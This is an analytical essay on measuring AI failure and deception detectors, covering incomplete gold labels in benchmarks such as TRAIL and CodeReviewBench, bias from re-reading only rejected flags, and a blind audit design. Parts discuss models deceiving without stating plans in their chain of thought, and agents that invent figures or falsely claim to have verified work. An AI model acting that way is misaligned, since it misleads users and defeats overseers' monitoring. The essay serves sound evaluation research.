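In the rainfall example, a careful reader can tell that the agent's claim to have checked its total is false. The trace doesn't show whether the agent was trying to deceive the user or merely produced a routine closing sentence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this uncertainty about intent is a fundamental obstacle to testing deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a trace as deceptive in this sense, a labeller has to know what the model believed and what it wanted.

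People often infer beliefs from actions, but they usually have a good idea of the goal. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't know there is food in it. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have just learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe something false.

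Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. The honesty benchmark MASK includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression, as in a story. MASK's rules would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the scene as real. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until someone asks.

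A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying so even when questioned. A labeller who knows the model is Gemini might label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues think it is better to treat the answer as honest. By contrast, models almost always dropped their MASK characters when told to stop role-playing.

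Labellers can miss deception when they rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A stated plan to deceive is usually enough to label a trace deceptive. But if a model deceives without writing down its plan, the labeller will record the trace as benign. If a detector catches the deception, its correct flag then counts as a false positive, while a detector that only looks for openly stated plans gets a perfect score. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, whose most sophisticated known deceptions rely on written reasoning, but they expect that more capable models may not need to write their plans down.

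Traces from real work don't solve the problem. An agent's actions may contradict its statements, which is useful evidence, but real settings also offer more innocent explanations for what it did. Controlled experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can change what the model has reason to believe, run it again and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A labeller who only reads the finished trace doesn't have that information.

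The argument is strongest for labels that depend on intent. A reader can identify a false statement, a deleted folder or an altered test without deciding what the model believed. Smith and colleagues accept that detecting such specific behaviours may be more practical for now, although it is a different goal from detecting strategic deception.

### Where a blind detector has an advantage

A blind detector runs without access to the gold labels, so the label author's first explanation can't influence it. It can process every step, including those after the first serious problem. Its own first flag could still influence later ones, because a language model writes them in sequence. Developers can reduce this risk by running the detector separately for each category or part of the trace, much as experimenters helped people find a second target by removing the first.

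A model can process a whole trace without using all of it. Some ATBench traces test this by having an early step create a risk that takes effect several turns later. On a set of long traces like these, GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict 96% of the time and QwQ-32B only 10%, so a weak detector may miss more than a tired person would.

Rarity should also affect a detector less than a human labeller. If the detector processes each trace separately, a thousand clean traces won't make it stop searching sooner on the next one, and developers can list rare categories as prominently as common ones in its instructions. This advantage could shrink if developers train the detector on hand-labelled traces, because it may then learn to overlook the same problems as the labellers. A detector may also draw on more knowledge of statistics or a programming library than the labeller has, and it can check a long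 trace in much less time. That knowledge can be wrong, so someone still has to verify its reports.

The evaluator effect applies to detectors too, so a detector's list of problems is also likely to be incomplete. The detector is useful because it may miss different problems than the label author does.

When a category's definition is unclear, a detector may apply one reading of it more consistently than a person would, but that doesn't make the reading correct. A detector that reads only the trace also can't tell whether the model intended to deceive. Detectors called probes have more information because they read the model's internal activity instead, but researchers still need reliable labels to find out whether a probe works. Re-reading a flag that matches no label can therefore show that the labeller overlooked a made-up figure or a false claim, but it may not settle a dispute over a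 category or a model's intent.

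## What turns up when rejected flags are read again?

People who re-read rejected flags usually find real problems among them, but they rarely publish both how many flags they read and how many they accepted. Without both numbers, nobody can estimate g, the share of unmatched flags that describe a real problem, or correct a detector's measured precision. It also matters what information the readers had and who they were, since some of these studies come from companies that sell the detectors.

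### Answers that a first reader called flawless

In an early study of this kind, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find faults in ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and returns a critique, a list of comments that each quote part of the answer and describe a problem with it. Most of its training data was code in which contractors had planted bugs, so the people who rated its critiques knew of at least one real fault to look for.

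McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", generating one critique for each. Most of the answers weren't code, so they were outside what CriticGPT had been trained on. When a critique named a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that a first had rated flawless.

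An answer rated "flawless" has no labeled problems, so every problem CriticGPT names in it is an unmatched flag, and CriticGPT's measured precision on these answers is necessarily zero. If the reviewers were right, its true precision is about 24%, counted by answer and for substantial problems only. In the bug-finding tests by Paina and colleagues, a panel of language models accepted a much higher share of unmatched findings, 84%, but the panel was judging bugs in code and didn't require a finding to change anyone's rating.

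Counting by answer also hides the quality of individual comments. In one published sample, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a safe folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the check on the folder was insecure. It also complained that opening the file in read mode might not suit every user, which is not much of a fault. A reviewer would be right to mark this answer down, and the whole critique would then count as upheld, including the second comment.

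The gap between 24% and 6% has several possible causes. The reviewers with critiques read only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas McAleese and colleagues don't say that the second raters did. If CriticGPT detects bad answers better than chance, the flagged answers are worse on average, and people would mark them down more often even without a critique. The critique may also have pointed out an error that reviewers would have overlooked, or persuaded them to accept a false complaint or treat a minor problem as serious.

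An experiment could separate these causes. To measure the effect of selection, experimenters could have reviewers rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. If the reviewers marked down 10% of them, 4 of the 18 points in the gap would come from selection and the other 14 from seeing the critique. To measure persuasion, experimenters could give reviewers answers known to be sound, along with plausible critiques of problems that don't exist, and count how often the reviewers marked the answers down.

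With that control, the share upheld could be corrected. Let r be the share of flagged answers in which the critique describes a substantial real problem, h the share of those real problems that reviewers accept, and q the share of false critiques that they accept. The share upheld, u, is then

u = rh + (1 − r)q

which gives

r = (u − q) / (h − q)

If reviewers accept every real problem and no false critiques, r is the reported 24%. If they also accept 10% of the false critiques, r falls to 16%. If they accept 24% of the false critiques, r is zero, and persuasion alone would explain the result. The reported figure could also be too low. If reviewers accept no false critiques but only 80% of the real problems, r is 30%. Neither acceptance rate is known for this study.

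McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented problems and trivial complaints than critiques written by people. But when contractors wrote their own reviews starting from CriticGPT's drafts, they often deleted some of its comments, and the finished reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's alone. This suggests that the contractors were checking at least some of its claims instead of just accepting them.

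Results were less encouraging in a test with a known right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve their choices, so a critique doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. But the problems were hard enough that the critic usually couldn't find the bugs either, so critiques may still help with ordinary answers.

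Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, remove the effect of selection by having the same people judge the same traces twice. Their program, the Universal Verifier, uses a web-browsing agent's trace, including its screenshots, to determine whether the agent completed its task. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase judged 106 traces, with at least two people on each. They first gave their verdicts without seeing the verifier's output, then looked at its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

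The annotators changed 16.6% of their success-or-failure judgements after seeing the verifier's reasoning. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, because the verifier had pointed to a failure that the annotators had missed. Their agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Selection can't explain these changes, but persuasion still could, since nobody tested whether the annotators would also accept a convincing false verdict. Even after seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators rejected many of its reports of failure. The verifier had called 62% of the runs they first labeled successes failures, and 35% of the runs they labeled successes after seeing its reasoning.

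### Fifty code changes and three rounds of labelling

*CodeReviewBench* gives the most detailed account of what a gold list leaves out in code review. Part of the benchmark compares review tools' comments on the same 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) with 136 gold issues. The pull requests come from five large open-source projects, including the monitoring tools Sentry and Grafana. Three companies have worked on the gold issues, one after another.

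Greptile created the original set in 2025, and Augment revised it later that year. Both companies sell code review tools. Utture (2025), who leads Augment's work on code review, describes the revision in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects*. Many of the pull requests contained several meaningful issues that were missing from the original list. Augment went through each pull request by hand, added and corrected entries, and checked them against the output of review tools. It also adjusted the severity ratings so that trivial suggestions would affect the scores less.

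Utture doesn't report how many issues Augment added or which tools' output it consulted. Both details matter because his results rank Augment's own tool first, with an F1 of 59%, ahead of Cursor's Bugbot at 49% and Greptile's tool at 45%. He also defines a false positive as an incorrect or irrelevant comment, but the scoring counts any comment without a matching gold issue as a false positive.

The third round came from Martian, the company that maintains CodeReviewBench. It removed one wrong issue, added new severity labels and set out a formal procedure for handling duplicates. It then looked for issues that were still missing, using the comments that the benchmark had scored as false:

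1. It collected the false positives of 20 review tools on each pull request.
2. It grouped comments with similar wording, using a measure (TF-IDF) that gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.
3. It kept the groups in which at least three independent families of tools had raised the same concern.

This left 41 groups, equal to about 30% of the number of gold issues. Someone then inspected the largest groups by hand and found that many described real bugs. Ten tools had reported an off-by-one error in code that sets the order of items on a page. Six had reported that a program could crash because it used an optional value without checking that the value existed. Five had flagged unfiltered HTML that could let an attacker run a script in a user's browser. Other groups described legitimate but minor points that the labelers may have left out on purpose.

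The 41 groups are only candidates for missing labels, because CodeReviewBench doesn't count how many describe genuine bugs. Tools trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so their agreement is only partial evidence. But the method also discards every problem that only one or two families found, and it can split a single concern into several small groups if the tools word it differently. The true number of missing issues could therefore be lower or higher than 41.

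If all 41 were real and nothing else was missing, the full list would have 177 issues, and a tool that reported exactly those would have a measured precision of 136/177, or 77%. If only 20 were real, a tool that reported exactly the full list would have a measured precision of 136/156, or 87%.

For a more typical case, suppose a tool makes 144 comments, of which 64 match different gold issues. Its measured precision is 44% and its recall is 47%, both close to the medians for the commercial tools in the benchmark. If 15 of its 80 unmatched comments correspond to 15 of the 41 groups, and all 41 groups are real issues, its precision rises to 79/144, or 55%. Its recall falls slightly, to 79/177, or 45%, because the expanded gold list also includes 26 issues that the tool missed.

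A single missing label can affect many tools' scores. The off-by-one error counted as a false positive for each of the ten tools that reported it, while the tools that missed it were not penalized. Adding the error to the list would raise the precision of those ten and lower the recall of the others.

Martian also found problems with issues on the list. All 20 tools missed the same six gold issues. Four of these were minor points of style that experienced reviewers would usually skip, rather than difficult bugs. At least three other gold issues were wrong or debatable. One was a complaint about using a Python 3.13 feature, although the project targets that version. Another was a complaint about an unfinished method, although the developer who wrote the pull request had confirmed that this was intentional.

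*CodeReviewBench* concludes that each round of curation found real issues the previous one had missed, with "no evidence of convergence". Three rounds are too few to tell whether the list is converging, especially without knowing how many real issues each round found. If Augment had added 60 issues and Martian could confirm only 20 more, for instance, the list might be nearing completion.

The paper's authors also have interests in the outcome. Most work at Martian, which uses the flaws in the gold set to argue for its other measure, based on whether developers act on a tool's comments. One author works at Greptile and another, Utture, at Augment, so two of the companies whose tools the benchmark ranks also helped write its labels. The paper discloses this and says its team audited the earlier data independently. It also notes that companies that run their own benchmarks consistently rank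 their own tool first.

The off-by-one error is real regardless of these interests, and outsiders can check it because the gold set is public. The interests matter more in doubtful cases, such as whether a minor comment belongs on the list. Tools differ in how many minor comments they make, so including or excluding them can change the ranking.

### Extra flags on TRAIL

Deshpande and colleagues chose four people with experience in software engineering and in debugging from logs to label TRAIL's agent traces, and assigned a separate set of 63 traces to measure agreement. The labellers found errors in all but four of the 148 traces. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the 841 labelled errors.

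Kartik and colleagues at FutureAGI tested their detector AgentCompass on these traces. Of the 1,987 spans, 575 have at least one labelled error, so the other 1,412 count as sound in the scoring. Of the spans that AgentCompass flagged, 65.7% had a label in the traces from research questions, but only 25.0% did in those from software tasks. Kartik and colleagues reviewed the false positives by hand and report that "a significant portion" were valid errors that the labellers had missed.

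They don't say how many flags they reviewed, how many they accepted, who did the reviewing or what counted as valid. Without those counts, "a significant portion" could mean a g of 0.2 or 0.6. On the software tasks, where measured precision is 25%, true precision would be 40% in the first case and 70% in the second.

Kartik and colleagues publish a comparison of the labels and the detector's findings for five traces, which shows the kinds of extra findings they meant. In two of the traces, the labels seem to omit a serious error. In one, the labels record that an agent printed a request for help as text instead of calling its search agent. AgentCompass also reported that the agent later made up its final answer. In the other, the labels record that a web search returned an irrelevant result. AgentCompass also reported that the main agent invented a number after its search agent had reported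 failure. An invented answer is a separate problem from a failed search, and a user would probably care about it more.

The other three are less clear. In the trace with repeated page-scrolling errors, AgentCompass also reported a lack of self-correction. In another, an agent invented an identification number for a plant database instead of looking it up. The label and AgentCompass both record this, but AgentCompass also reported that the agent had failed to carry out its own plan, which may be a deeper explanation of the same mistake. In the last trace, an agent printed 1,000 characters of a file although the limit was 500. The label is a failure to follow instructions, while AgentCompass classed the error as a security risk involving exposed data. They differ on the category and severity of the same problem, and the label seems at least as reasonable.

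Another of their examples raises a similar question. AgentCompass flagged a plan for not specifying which tool the agent should use to consult a database, but the labellers hadn't marked this as a separate error. If the agent then invented the data, the vague plan may have been the cause, but a reader could also consider the missing detail harmless until the agent acted on it.

Kartik and colleagues also use the missing labels to explain why AgentCompass's overall quality scores for the traces correlate only moderately with the human scores, at 0.43 on the research questions and 0.41 on the software tasks. They argue that a detector that finds additional valid errors should give lower scores than people did, so a moderate correlation is expected and even desirable. That may be part of the explanation, but if a detector flagged many false errors, its scores would also correlate poorly with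 the human scores. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence beyond the correlation, such as a count of the valid flags.

### Mistakes in TRAIL's labels

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* describes three kinds of problem with the labels themselves. The paper comes from Deepchecks, another company with its own evaluation system.

A rejected flag can identify a real error but mark a different span from the label. In one trace, a model repeatedly calls the page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The trace records each attempt as two spans, one for the model's call and one for the tool's failure. The labels mark the tool's span at steps 4 and 5 and the model's span at steps 6 and 7, although the cause is the same each time. A detector that always flagged the model's span, where the mistake began, would find the problem at all four steps. Only two of its flags would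 match the labels, so its precision and recall on these steps would both be 50%. A detector that always flagged the tool's span would get the same score.

Some categories also have overlapping definitions. TRAIL has one category for deviating from the task and another for not following instructions. In one trace, a model skipped its planned search and answered from memory, and the labels record this action under both categories. A detector could reasonably report it once, under either category, but would then miss the other label.

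The most serious problem is a label that the trace contradicts. The agent made two searches, both with real search terms, but was labelled as wasting resources by calling the search tool repeatedly with empty input. The first query was too specific and returned an error message with advice to use a less specific one. The agent responded sensibly by simplifying its query, and the second search succeeded.

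Deepchecks gives one example of each problem and doesn't estimate how many of the 841 labels are affected. It stands to gain from reporting them, since it uses the overlapping categories to explain some of its own difficulties in scoring. But its system had the best results on TRAIL, so it had little reason to discredit the benchmark. Readers can check all three examples against the published traces.

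On the software tasks, 86.0% of the spans that Deepchecks' system flagged had a label, compared with 25.0% of those that AgentCompass flagged. A detector can evidently reach a high measured precision on these traces despite missing labels. AgentCompass may still have found many real problems that Deepchecks' system didn't flag, for example if it flagged far more spans. But without a count of the real problems among AgentCompass's false positives, the large difference makes it harder to accept that missing labels explain most of them.

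### Failed runs with a success label

Missing labels also affect benchmarks that give each run a single verdict. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 traces of web-browsing agents, with verdicts from expert annotators. The annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, which suggests the verdicts are fairly reliable.

Rosset and colleagues checked 30 of these traces, all from runs that had ended within the permitted number of steps and that the annotators had labelled successful. They overturned 8 of the 30 labels, judging those runs to be failures under their own guidelines. This result doesn't measure a detector's precision, because the sample wasn't a set of flags. It also doesn't estimate the error rate of all the annotators' verdicts, because Rosset and colleagues didn't check any runs labelled as failures.

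They call this a false positive rate of about 0.27. That term usually means the share of actual failures wrongly labelled as successes, but this figure is the share of labelled successes that were actually failures. The sample is also small. If the 30 traces were drawn at random from the runs that qualified, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 44%.

Some of the 8 may reflect different standards rather than missed failures. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, a run succeeds if a reasonable user would consider the task done. The guidelines allow small deviations, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not unrequested actions with real consequences, such as buying a warranty along with a product. The automatic judge published with AgentRewardBench reports side effects separately from success. An annotator who also separates the two could label a run successful despite a harmful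 side effect, while Rosset and colleagues would label it a failure.

If the 8 runs did fail, a failure detector that flagged all of them would have 8 correct reports counted as false positives. The same labeling errors could raise the score of a program judged on how often its success verdicts are right, because wrongly calling one of these runs a success would count as correct.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had already used language models to look for wrong labels in simpler data. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), they had several models judge examples from datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source, and treated disagreement with a label as a sign that it might be wrong. They found a substantial number of label errors, and correcting them raised the models' measured performance. Each label was a single verdict on a short text, so checking one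 takes much less work than re-reading a flag on a long trace.

### How many flags were upheld?

Even when studies give numbers, these may not be comparable, because the studies set different thresholds for what counts as a real problem. McAleese and colleagues counted only problems that substantially lowered an answer's rating. TRAIL's labels include much smaller ones. For example, one trace has a labelled error for leaving out a formatting tag, though its human raters gave it a perfect overall score of 5. A reviewer would reject a flag for that missing tag under McAleese and colleagues' standard but uphold it under TRAIL's.

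The table gives the share of re-read flags that reviewers upheld, with a dash where there is no such figure.

| Source | What people read again | Who judged it | Share of flags upheld | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | "Flawless" answers in which CriticGPT named a problem | Reviewers who saw the critique | 24%, counted by answer | Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers |
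| *CodeReviewBench* | The largest of 41 groups of unmatched comments | Not named | — | "Many" described genuine bugs |
| Kartik and colleagues | AgentCompass's unmatched flags on TRAIL | Not named | — | "A significant portion" were valid |
| *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* | TRAIL's labels, not flags | Deepchecks | — | One example of a label that the trace contradicts |
| Rosset and colleagues | 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled successful, not flags | Rosset and colleagues | — | 8 of the 30 success labels overturned |

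## Does re-reading favour the detector?

Re-reading can favour the detector, even when everyone involved is honest, because people re-read only the flags that don't match a hand-made label. Those flags start out counted as wrong, and the re-reader either leaves them that way or changes them to correct. Flags that match a label already count as correct, so nobody checks them again. Measured precision can therefore rise or stay the same, but it can't fall, however poor the detector is.

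The detector in the earlier example raised 60 flags, 36 of which match one of 80 labels. Suppose this time that none of the 24 unmatched flags describes a real problem. The re-reader sees each flag with the detector's explanation. Language models can write plausible explanations for false flags as well as true ones, and the re-reader accepts six of the 24 false flags. Precision rises from 36/60 (60%) to 42/60 (70%), although nobody has found a new problem. If the six imaginary problems join the list of labels, measured recall also rises, from 36/80 (45%) to 42/86 (49%).

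If no unmatched flag is real but the re-reader accepts a share q of them, precision rises by q(1 − p), where p is the measured precision. With q at 25%, a detector measured at 90% gains 2.5 percentage points and one measured at 10% gains 22.5. Results like those of Paina and colleagues are the most vulnerable to this error, because most of the findings they counted as valid matched no label.

### Discrepant analysis

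Medical statisticians have argued since the 1990s about the same practice, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, explain it with tests for chlamydia. The usual reference was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses some infections, so a more sensitive new test appears to give false positives when it detects them. Laboratories therefore ran a third test, the resolver, on the specimens where the first two disagreed, and recalculated the new test's accuracy from the revised results.

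Alonzo and Pepe work through data on 324 patients. The new test was positive for 27 of them, and culture confirmed 20, which gives a precision of 74%. The resolver found an infection in 4 of the other 7, so precision rose to 24/27, or 89%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 20/23, or 87%, against culture alone. It rose to 24/26, or 92%, because the resolver added the 4 new infections and overturned one of the 3 culture positives that the new test had missed.

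But 294 specimens were negative on both of the original tests, and discrepant analysis never re-examines those. When the resolver was run on them too, it found 2 more infections. If every patient with a positive culture or a positive resolver result counts as infected, recall is 24/29, or 83%, which is lower than it was before the discrepant results were resolved. If the resolver had found 9 infections among the 294 instead of 2, recall would have been 67%.

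Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the practice inflates sensitivity and specificity (the share of uninfected people whom a test clears), even when the resolver is perfect. A perfect resolver can't correct errors it doesn't receive. Alonzo and Pepe show that resolving only the disagreements can't lower sensitivity, specificity or precision, because every specimen that changes category moves from disagreement to agreement.

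Rechecking only some of the cases distorts precision less than recall, as in the 80-label example. In the chlamydia data, precision is 89% whether or not the laboratory retests the double negatives. Re-reading only the unmatched flags would give a failure detector's true precision if every matched flag were correct and the re-reader made no mistakes. Culture comes close to meeting the first condition, but hand-made labels are less reliable. A person reading a persuasive explanation is also a less reliable resolver than a laboratory test. Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about resolvers that make the same kinds of error as the new test, as a language model checking another language model's flags may well do.

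Discrepant analysis also had defenders. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, Green, Black and Johnson (1998) compared its bias with that of culture alone. They concluded that its bias in specificity is small and generally smaller than culture's. They were less confident about sensitivity, where the result depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower. Their defence is reasonable and also applies to failure detectors, since counting every unmatched flag as a false positive gives a biased figure too.

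Hadgu replied in *Discrepant analysis* that the overestimates can be large enough to matter clinically. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who is ill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar view in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which tells manufacturers not to calculate accuracy from results revised in this way. The FDA accepts that resolving disagreements with a true reference standard can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. For unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the laboratory must also apply that standard to at least some of the cases where the tests agreed.

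Manufacturers can still investigate disagreements, provided they keep the original figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, for example, reports the extra tests on discrepant specimens but does not use them to recalculate performance. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3% after the discrepant results were retested, although 34 of the 62 disagreements remained unresolved.

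As a remedy, Alonzo and Pepe propose a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines culture and the resolver without using the new test's result. To save money, a laboratory can run the resolver on random samples of the culture-negative specimens and scale up the counts. If it tests one in ten of the specimens that were negative on both culture and the new test and finds 2 infections, it counts 20.

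Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) warn in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* that a common kind of composite standard is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if no component gives false positives and the composite's errors are unrelated to the new test's. According to *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, including more tests can also make a composite less accurate. If a second reader of traces sees the detector's explanations, the condition about unrelated errors is not met, because any mistake an explanation causes is one the detector made first.

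### How a false flag gets accepted

Seeing the detector's argument early can anchor the reader, pulling their verdict towards the detector's. A flag legitimately helps by pointing to a step that the label author may have skimmed. But it also supplies a conclusion, and a reader who has seen it may look for a reason to reject the flag instead of asking whether anything is wrong at that step.

Medical researchers often don't guard against this risk. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviews 81 studies in which a panel of experts settled the diagnosis. Only 31% of the studies clearly kept the panel from knowing the result of the test being evaluated, though others may have done so too, since many described their methods poorly.

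In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) provide some evidence from an audit of their own rule-based detectors, run on traces of agents solving arithmetic problems with a faulty calculator. One author reviewed 90 traces with the detectors' labels visible, and confirmed all the labels on 67 of them in a single step. This reviewer agreed with the detector in all 19 cases on whether the agent had recovered from a calculator error. Two annotators who couldn't see the labels agreed with it in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases.

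That gap is too small to establish anchoring, and the comparison is confounded because the reviewer had chosen the 90 traces and the team had revised the detector after reading them. The same reviewer did not always accept the visible labels, rejecting 14 of 81 on whether the agent had checked its work. It is similarly unclear how much of the difference between CriticGPT's 24% and 6% comes from persuasion.

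Re-readers also accept flags that are true but trivial. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared image software with technologists who read culture plates for a drug-resistant bacterium. Where the two disagreed, a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the image. Some plates had a colony that the technologist had missed, and others had only background pigment or a borderline colour that the laboratory wouldn't have followed up. A re-reader who had to answer yes or no would have had to count each borderline plate as either a correct flag or a false alarm.

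Re-reading favours a failure detector when the re-reader judges flags by a looser standard than the one used for the labels. Suppose that 8 of the 24 unmatched flags describe trivial faults, such as an oddly named file, and the re-reader accepts all 8. Precision rises to 44/60, or 73%. But the trivial faults that the detector missed should then count too. If the traces contain 120 trivial faults in all, the list of problems grows from 80 to 200 and recall falls to 44/200, or 22%. Publishing the 73% precision beside the old recall of 45% would take the better figure from each standard.

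The third source of error is having the detector's builder judge its flags. Builders know what a vague flag was meant to report and can fill in what is missing, and each flag they accept improves their own result. They may also adjust the detector to fit the traces they are reading. Adeniji and colleagues' original detector agreed with the reviewer in 14 of 18 cases on whether a calculator error mattered to the answer, and the revised one agreed in all 18 on the same traces. They revised their detector for recovery in a similar way, and say that its agreement with the reviewer is an upper bound. The label author is no better as a judge, because they have a reason to defend the original list.

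### A sounder way to re-read

These weaknesses suggest a different procedure, which takes more preparation but not necessarily much more reading.

1. Before anyone looks at the flags, write down what counts as a problem, how serious it has to be and how to treat the borderline cases that are easy to foresee. If the original labels used another threshold, relabel a sample with the new one.
2. Draw random samples of the unmatched flags, the matched flags and the places that the detector didn't flag. Record what share of each group the sample covers.
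3. Turn every item into a neutral question about one place in a trace. For the false claim in the rainfall example, the question could be "Did the agent do what it reports at step 7?" Write equally specific questions for the unflagged places, then remove all flags, explanations and gold labels and shuffle the items.
4. Give them to at least two readers who built neither the detector nor the labels. They should work separately, see the whole trace and be free to answer that they can't tell.
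5. Restore the flags, scale each sample up to the size of its group and publish the results for each reader beside the original score.

Sampling the matched flags as well as the unmatched ones can lower the measured precision. Suppose readers examine 12 of the 24 unmatched flags and judge 4 to be real, then examine 18 of the 36 matched flags and judge 16 to be real. Scaled up, that gives 8 correct unmatched flags and 32 correct matched flags, so precision is 40/60, or 67%. If they had read only the unmatched flags, they would have counted all 36 matched flags as correct and reported 44/60, or 73%.

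The unflagged items keep readers from assuming that every item is a suspected failure, and they make it possible to estimate recall. They have to be well chosen, because readers will soon guess which items were flagged if those all come with pointed questions and the others with bland ones.

A reader who isn't shown the explanation can overlook a real problem, just as the label author did. Asking about a particular step reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, especially if recognising the fault takes specialist knowledge. One solution is to add a second round that shows the explanations, mixed with invented ones as in the control suggested for CriticGPT, and to keep the verdicts from both rounds.

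### Sixty calculator faults

Adeniji and colleagues used much of this design in a smaller test within their audit. Their agents solved arithmetic word problems, and each call to the calculator had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value. Sometimes the agent noticed the error and repeated the calculation, and sometimes it carried on with the right number without comment. For example, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3 and the agent used 6 in the next step. Adeniji and colleagues call this a quiet replacement. Their detector flags a quiet replacement if the correct value appears later, the agent never repeats the same call, and its next two passages of reasoning contain none of 19 phrases that suggest it noticed the error.

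Across seven models, the detector flagged 1,020 calculator faults as quiet replacements. In another 2,148, it could tell what had happened to the wrong value but did not flag a quiet replacement. Adeniji and colleagues drew 30 faults from each group, shuffled them and hid the flags. Two annotators then judged whether the agent had used the true value without repeating the call or saying that the tool was wrong. No gold labels had already sorted the flags into matched and unmatched, so the annotators could reject any flag in the sample.

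| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a clear answer | 47 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Precision of the flag | 20/23, or 87% | 21/28, or 75% |
| 95% interval for precision | 66% to 97% | 55% to 89% |
| Estimated recall | 50% | 71% |

The recall figures depend on scaling each sample up to the size of its group, because the unflagged group is more than twice as large as the flagged one. Annotator 1 judged 20 of the 23 sampled flagged events and 10 of the 24 sampled unflagged events to be quiet replacements. Scaling up gives about 887 quiet replacements among the flagged events (1,020 × 20/23) and about 895 among the rest (2,148 × 10/24), so recall is 887/1,782, or 50%. Without scaling, it would be 20/30, or 67%.

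Much of the difference between the annotators comes from the rule that repeating an identical call is not a quiet replacement. The agent had done this in 8 of the 10 events that Annotator 1 counted as misses, and Annotator 2 judged all eight not to be quiet replacements. If those eight don't count as misses, recall against Annotator 1 rises from 50% to 83%. Other disagreements also involved borderline cases, such as when the agent redid the calculation with a different expression or wrote "verify" without admitting an error. Writing down a ruling on repeated calls beforehand, and checking that both annotators understood it, would probably have removed the largest disagreement.

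The annotators agreed on which value the agent carried forward in 32 of 35 events, but they agreed on whether this was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42. They also labelled a separate random sample of 40 traces for, among other things, whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, and their agreement on this had a kappa of only 0.29. The detector's agreement was 0.28 with one annotator and −0.18 with the other. Blind readers can remove the detector's influence on the verdict, but when they disagree this much about what verification is, low agreement with either of them doesn't show that the detector is wrong.

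### Over-flagging or missed labels?

Another audit had weaker blinding. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations in 225 traces of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks, such as looking for anomalies in a chiller's water flow. They counted skipped steps and actions outside an agent's role as hallucinations, as well as invented facts. A language-model judge and one human reviewer each assessed every trace. The results below cover the 224 traces with complete labels.

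| | Reviewer found a hallucination | Reviewer found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a hallucination | 141 | 36 |
| Judge found none | 12 | 35 |

Measured against the reviewers' labels, the judge had a recall of 92.2% (141/153) and a precision of 79.7% (141/177). It flagged 36 traces that the reviewers did not, which Badave and colleagues describe as over-flagging.

They also describe the human review as blind, but each reviewer received a file containing both the trace and the judge's assessment, including the type and location of the hallucination. Reviewers were told to ignore the assessment until they had reached their own view, and then to compare the two, so the blinding depended on their self-control. A reviewer who glanced at the assessment early might have been swayed into confirming a false flag or passing a trace that the judge had wrongly cleared, and either error would make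 the judge look better.

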